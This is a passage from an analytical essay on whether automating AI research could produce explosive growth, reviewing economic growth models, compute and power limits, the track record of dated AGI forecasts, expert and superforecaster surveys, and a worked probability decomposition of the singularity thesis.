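The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), drops that assumption. In its model, progress in one field raises research productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

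Two fields can pass this test together even if neither would pass it alone. Suppose a 10% improvement in software raises yearly progress in software by 6% and in chips by 5%, while a 10% improvement in chips raises yearly progress in chips by 6% and in software by 5%. If only software improves by 10%, its yearly progress rises by just 6%, so its percentage growth slows. If both improve by 10%, yearly progress in each rises by about 11%, and growth accelerates. For larger networks of fields, the model puts these effects in a matrix (a square table). Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies itself, is above 1, and in this example it is 1.1.

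In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other fields, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity here means infinite output in the model, so the figure is better read as a sign of how quickly growth would rise before something stopped it. Full automation is also a demanding assumption, given that AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August. The economic loops would also be slower than the software loop, because they depend on earning money, building factories and making chips.

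### Chips, power and a short burst

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other resources, probably within a decade. Chip production, data and delays inside the hardware could also limit growth. If software kept contributing its usual share of progress, it would improve another thousandfold over the same period. Together these give a ten-million-fold increase, or about fivefold a year for ten years, which is slower than the recent pace of at least tenfold a year.

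Local politics may stop the growth of computing power sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that opposition from residents led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips would also hold back software, because many of the best algorithms show their full benefit only in very large models. By one estimate, training efficiency has recently improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. If computing power stopped growing, there would be too little of it to run some of the better algorithms that AI discovered.

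A brief acceleration could still matter greatly. If software could improve at most a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, it would reach that ceiling in the worked example in about six years with λ − β at 0.2, and in about twenty years with λ − β at −0.2. Forethought argues that AI could fit a century's technological progress into a decade, and illustrates this by speeding up the last century tenfold. Governments would have had a tenth of the time to make the same decisions. People would have first walked on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

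Falling research productivity alone wouldn't prevent a century of progress in ten years. If β is 3.4, as Bloom and colleagues found for the whole economy, λ is 1 and productivity normally grows 1.5% a year, that much progress would need about 1,600 times today's research effort by the end of the decade. Forethought estimates that AI's total research effort grows about 25-fold a year. If that trend continued after AI matched human research effort, AI would pass the required level within three years. But laboratories, clinical trials and power stations can't grow that fast. Forethought therefore expects the largest gains in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

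## The record of past forecasts and the confidence the evidence allows

Nobody can yet compare a model of self-improvement with an actual intelligence explosion. Forecasts of when machines will match people are easier to judge, because they go back decades and many of the predicted dates have passed.

### Predictions that named a date

One forerunner of the singularity thesis predates the computer. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction, and he later applied the same "Law of Acceleration" to thought (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). Most later predictions came from people who knew computers well. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* lists predictions by Vinge and by Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, who helped found AI as a field.

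| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Technological progress resembles "a straight line to infinity" | 2025 | Failed |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer beats the world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine this century is "more probable than not" | 2000 | Did not happen |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines are "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Failed |
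| Minsky, 1970 | Human-level AI in three to eight years | 1978 | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers reach human-level intelligence | 2010 | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" | 2023 | Missed, though "means" is vague |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
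| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and intelligence far beyond it by 2050 | 2040 and 2050 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AGI, with 2027 as the single most likely year | 2027 | Not yet due |

All the predictions that have come due were too early. This is partly inevitable, because until human-level AI arrives, anyone who said it would have arrived by now is wrong, whether it is a century away or a week away. The failures show that Simon and Minsky were much more confident than their evidence allowed, but not that human-level AI will never arrive. Good was more careful, since "more probable than not" leaves nearly an even chance of being wrong.

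Famous failed forecasts are also a biased sample, because bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones. In a 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie, most of the computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014.

Some forecasts give readers nothing to check before the predicted date. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge called the singularity inevitable in 1983 while writing that the technical process behind it "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". A forecaster who describes the intermediate steps can find out much sooner if the forecast is wrong.

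### How the forecast behind *AI 2027* moved

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes step by step how AI might take over AI research and soon become superintelligent. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a forecast in 2021 covering the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that forecast reads like "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge, but few people on either side of this debate can point to a past forecast as good.

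For Kokotajlo and his co-authors, 2027 was the mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Many readers took it as the median, the date by which the forecasters thought the chance reached 50%. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028, 13% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Press reports such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with later dates from a new model, which made the change look larger than it was.

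The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland for when AGI will arrive. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
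| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The dates have since moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

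Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved by more than forty years between 2018 and the end of 2022. He had good reasons to change his mind, but anyone who had planned around his date would have needed a new plan. The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and only about four years apart in early 2026, so sharing evidence and building models together seems to have narrowed their differences.

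In a later update, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it described. The group also counted some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public concern about AI had risen much less than the group expected. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of estimating the date of an automated coder gave similar answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced them.

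The new forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes them more useful for studying the technology but harder to prove wrong, because a missed date will not count against them if governments slow AI down.

### The sceptics' record

Sceptics seldom give dates, so their predictions seldom come due. Some of their claims are still specific enough to judge.

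Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to one. He later said he had only described the programs of the time. That is a fair defence of the sentence, but his readers had taken chess as an example of what rule-following machines would struggle to do, and the example was a poor guide to the future.

In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He gave no date, and no singularity in Good's sense has happened, so events have not refuted him. But AI systems now prove famous conjectures and do a growing share of AI research, which are more than slight reasons to believe in one, even if someone can think them insufficient.

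Modis argued in 2021 that if progress were accelerating as believers in the singularity describe, the previous twenty years should have produced roughly five milestones as important as the transistor or the Internet, and he could find none. This is a better kind of argument because it tests the trend against a count. But the count depends on who decides what is important, and importance usually becomes clear only later. His observation may still be right about 2001 to 2021, but it was a poor guide to the next five years.

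Popular Science quoted the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam as saying that "we're just building better and better specialized systems", with no trend towards general AI. Naam was right about his examples, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess. But his claim about the trend has proved wrong, because a single language model now writes software, proves theorems and answers questions in dozens of fields. Other sceptics described earlier made the same mistake when they said machines would not be able to hold a conversation or write elementary programs.

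Believers have mostly expected machines to match people too soon, and sceptics have often said machines would never do things that they later did. These errors are little evidence about whether superintelligence would quickly follow human-level machines, because nobody has been able to test that.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, took 95 predictions from a collection going back to 1950, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date for human-level AI. They used the dates to test two popular jokes about forecasters. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan, so the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death was false. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which gave some support to the joke that AI is always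 about twenty years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, and that they had instead used one that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

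The original conclusion nevertheless still appears in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review, and people then checked those drafts.

Armstrong later divided the predictions by the kind of person who made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
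|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to build AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are small, but people trying to build general AI expect it much sooner than other AI researchers do. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen that work because they already thought it would succeed.

Even without the spreadsheet, Armstrong and Sotala would distrust the dates because people who forecast AI get little feedback on their predictions. Experts become good at prediction when they make similar predictions often and quickly learn how each one turned out. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have to wait that long for it. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which is progress through money and steady work, from insight, which needs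 an unexpected idea. Managers can estimate reasonably well how long grind will take, but nobody can predict when an insight will come, and Armstrong and Sotala give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

### What surveys of experts have found

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they also reach people who would never publish a prediction. The table gives the date by which the typical respondent thought the chance would reach 50%.

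| Survey | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040–2050 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

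The earliest figure comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose respondents put the chance at 90% by 2075. The 2022 and 2023 figures are those reported by Sarma and colleagues. The newest come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on short-term questions.

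The institute's definition of AGI is close to the parity claim. A system must outperform 90% of human professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the expert put the chance of this happening by 2039 at 25% and by 2050 at 50%. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

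Some of these answers still fit the joke about AI being twenty years away, since the 2023 median and the experts' median from 2026 were both 24 years ahead. But between 2022 and 2023 the median date moved 13 years earlier, whereas a forecast that always stayed twenty years away would move one year later every year. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, although the site's definition is easier to satisfy than most.

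These surveys are mainly about parity. In a 2017 survey, researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Of those who answered, 12% thought this quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. If the five answers stand for chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, the average is 43%. The wide spread of answers matters more than this average. The researchers also answered long before AI played any noticeable part in AI research.

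### Selection, framing and commercial interest

The results of every survey depend on who is asked. AI Impacts says that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. Both biases make the published dates too early, and AI Impacts knows of no other substantial biases in AI predictions.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. In 2023, the same survey asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would fully automate labour. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. Sarma and colleagues think full automation also requires companies to put the machines to use, which might explain some of the 69-year gap. But a job consists of tasks, so it is hard to believe that respondents had one consistent picture of the future. More likely, the word "task" made them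 think of things AI already does, while "labour" made them think of jobs like nursing and plumbing.

People who sell AI have an obvious reason to predict that it will soon be powerful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Anthropic has forecast AGI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that forecast to be clearly false by mid-2027, though it expected AI that could usually finish a research engineer's full day of work. Altman has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither date has arrived. The companies' commercial interest is a reason to give their forecasts little weight on their own, but not to ignore the evidence published with them.

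A forecast can also change what it predicts. Gordon Moore called his law of chip progress "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company in the industry planned to keep up with it. A forecast that AGI will arrive soon might likewise attract the money needed to make it come true. It might also alarm governments into slowing AI down, which would help make the forecast false.

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift towards earlier dates a robust signal because surveys, markets and forecasting models all show it. They give specific dates a low confidence rating. They seem right to trust the shift more than the dates, but the agreement proves less than they suggest, because the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build forecasting models all saw the same language models improve at the same time.

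### How forecasters did over one year

Short-term forecasts provide the feedback that long-term ones lack. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group leaned toward expecting rapid progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
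|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity exercises | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

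The forecasters predicted test scores well but were wrong by a factor of about two on revenue and about three on public concern. Scores that researchers measure every month are easier to extrapolate than the reactions of customers and voters. This is a problem for forecasts of a singularity, which depend on AI's effects on the world as well as its scores.

Over one year, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so that year's results give no reason to prefer either group's view of the next twenty. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found a similar result for forecasts made in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists were equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

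Some recent forecasts have been too cautious. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Progress in mathematics was faster still. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 30% chance comes to 2% a year, and an 81% chance comes to about 5%. Alpöge's part in the proof leaves some room to dispute whether AI solved the problem,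 but hardly any of these experts can have expected that question to arise so soon.

### Turning the thesis into a probability

A list of reasons for and against the thesis doesn't tell anyone how strongly to believe it. One way to get a number is to multiply the chances of its three claims:

chance of a singularity = P(parity by a given date) × P(leap, if parity) × P(speed, if leap)

Suppose the date is 2100, and the leap counts as fast if it takes less than ten years. If parity has a probability of 0.9, the leap 0.5 and speed 0.4, the combined probability is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, or 18%. These inputs are invented for illustration, as are those the table adds for a believer and a sceptic.

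| | Parity by 2100 | Leap, if parity | Speed, if leap | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| Middle case | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 18% |
| Believer | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 71% |

The believer's estimate is fifty times the sceptic's, and hardly any of that gap comes from parity. Their figures differ by a factor of 1.4 on parity, 4.5 on the leap and 8 on speed. Adopting the believer's figure for parity would raise the sceptic's estimate only from 1.4% to 2%, while adopting the believer's figure for speed instead would raise it to 11%. Another year of impressive test results will therefore do little to settle the argument unless they also provide evidence about growth.

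An earlier date of 2039 lowers the total to 4%, using the expert panel's rough 20% chance of parity by then and the middle case's other figures. Anyone who thinks a singularity 90% likely by 2100 needs the three chances to average about 97%. The charge of fideism applies most strongly to people who hold that view without strong evidence for the leap and for speed. Those who accept Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence would give estimates close to those in the sceptic's row.

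The multiplication goes wrong if people guess each factor separately. For example, improving AI might be equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the leap has a 0.9 chance and speed has a 0.8 chance. If it is hard, each has a 0.1 chance. The averages are 0.5 for the leap and 0.45 for speed, which multiply to about 0.23. But the true chance of both is 0.72 if improvement is easy and 0.01 if it is hard, which averages to about 0.37. If the leap happens, improvement is probably easy, which raises the chance of speed from 0.45 to 0.73.

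The formula also omits any route that doesn't require parity, such as a machine that excels only at AI research. Any chance of such a route would add to the total.

The three inputs have very different support. Parity rests mostly on observation, because researchers can test machines on human work and watch the results change, although the date still requires extrapolation. Speed rests on models based partly on measurements of software progress and research effort, but small changes in the exponents turn acceleration into slowdown. The leap comes closest to resting on judgement alone. Machines have gone far beyond people at chess and Go, but nobody knows whether research ability has as much room above the human level or how to measure it.

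New evidence can change the total. Suppose METR repeats its study of Anthropic next year, and the chance of finding a further doubling in the pace of progress is 60% if the speed claim is true and 20% if it is false. Finding the doubling would raise the middle case's probability of the speed claim from 40% to 67%, and the total from 18% to 30%. Not finding it would lower them to 25% and 11%.
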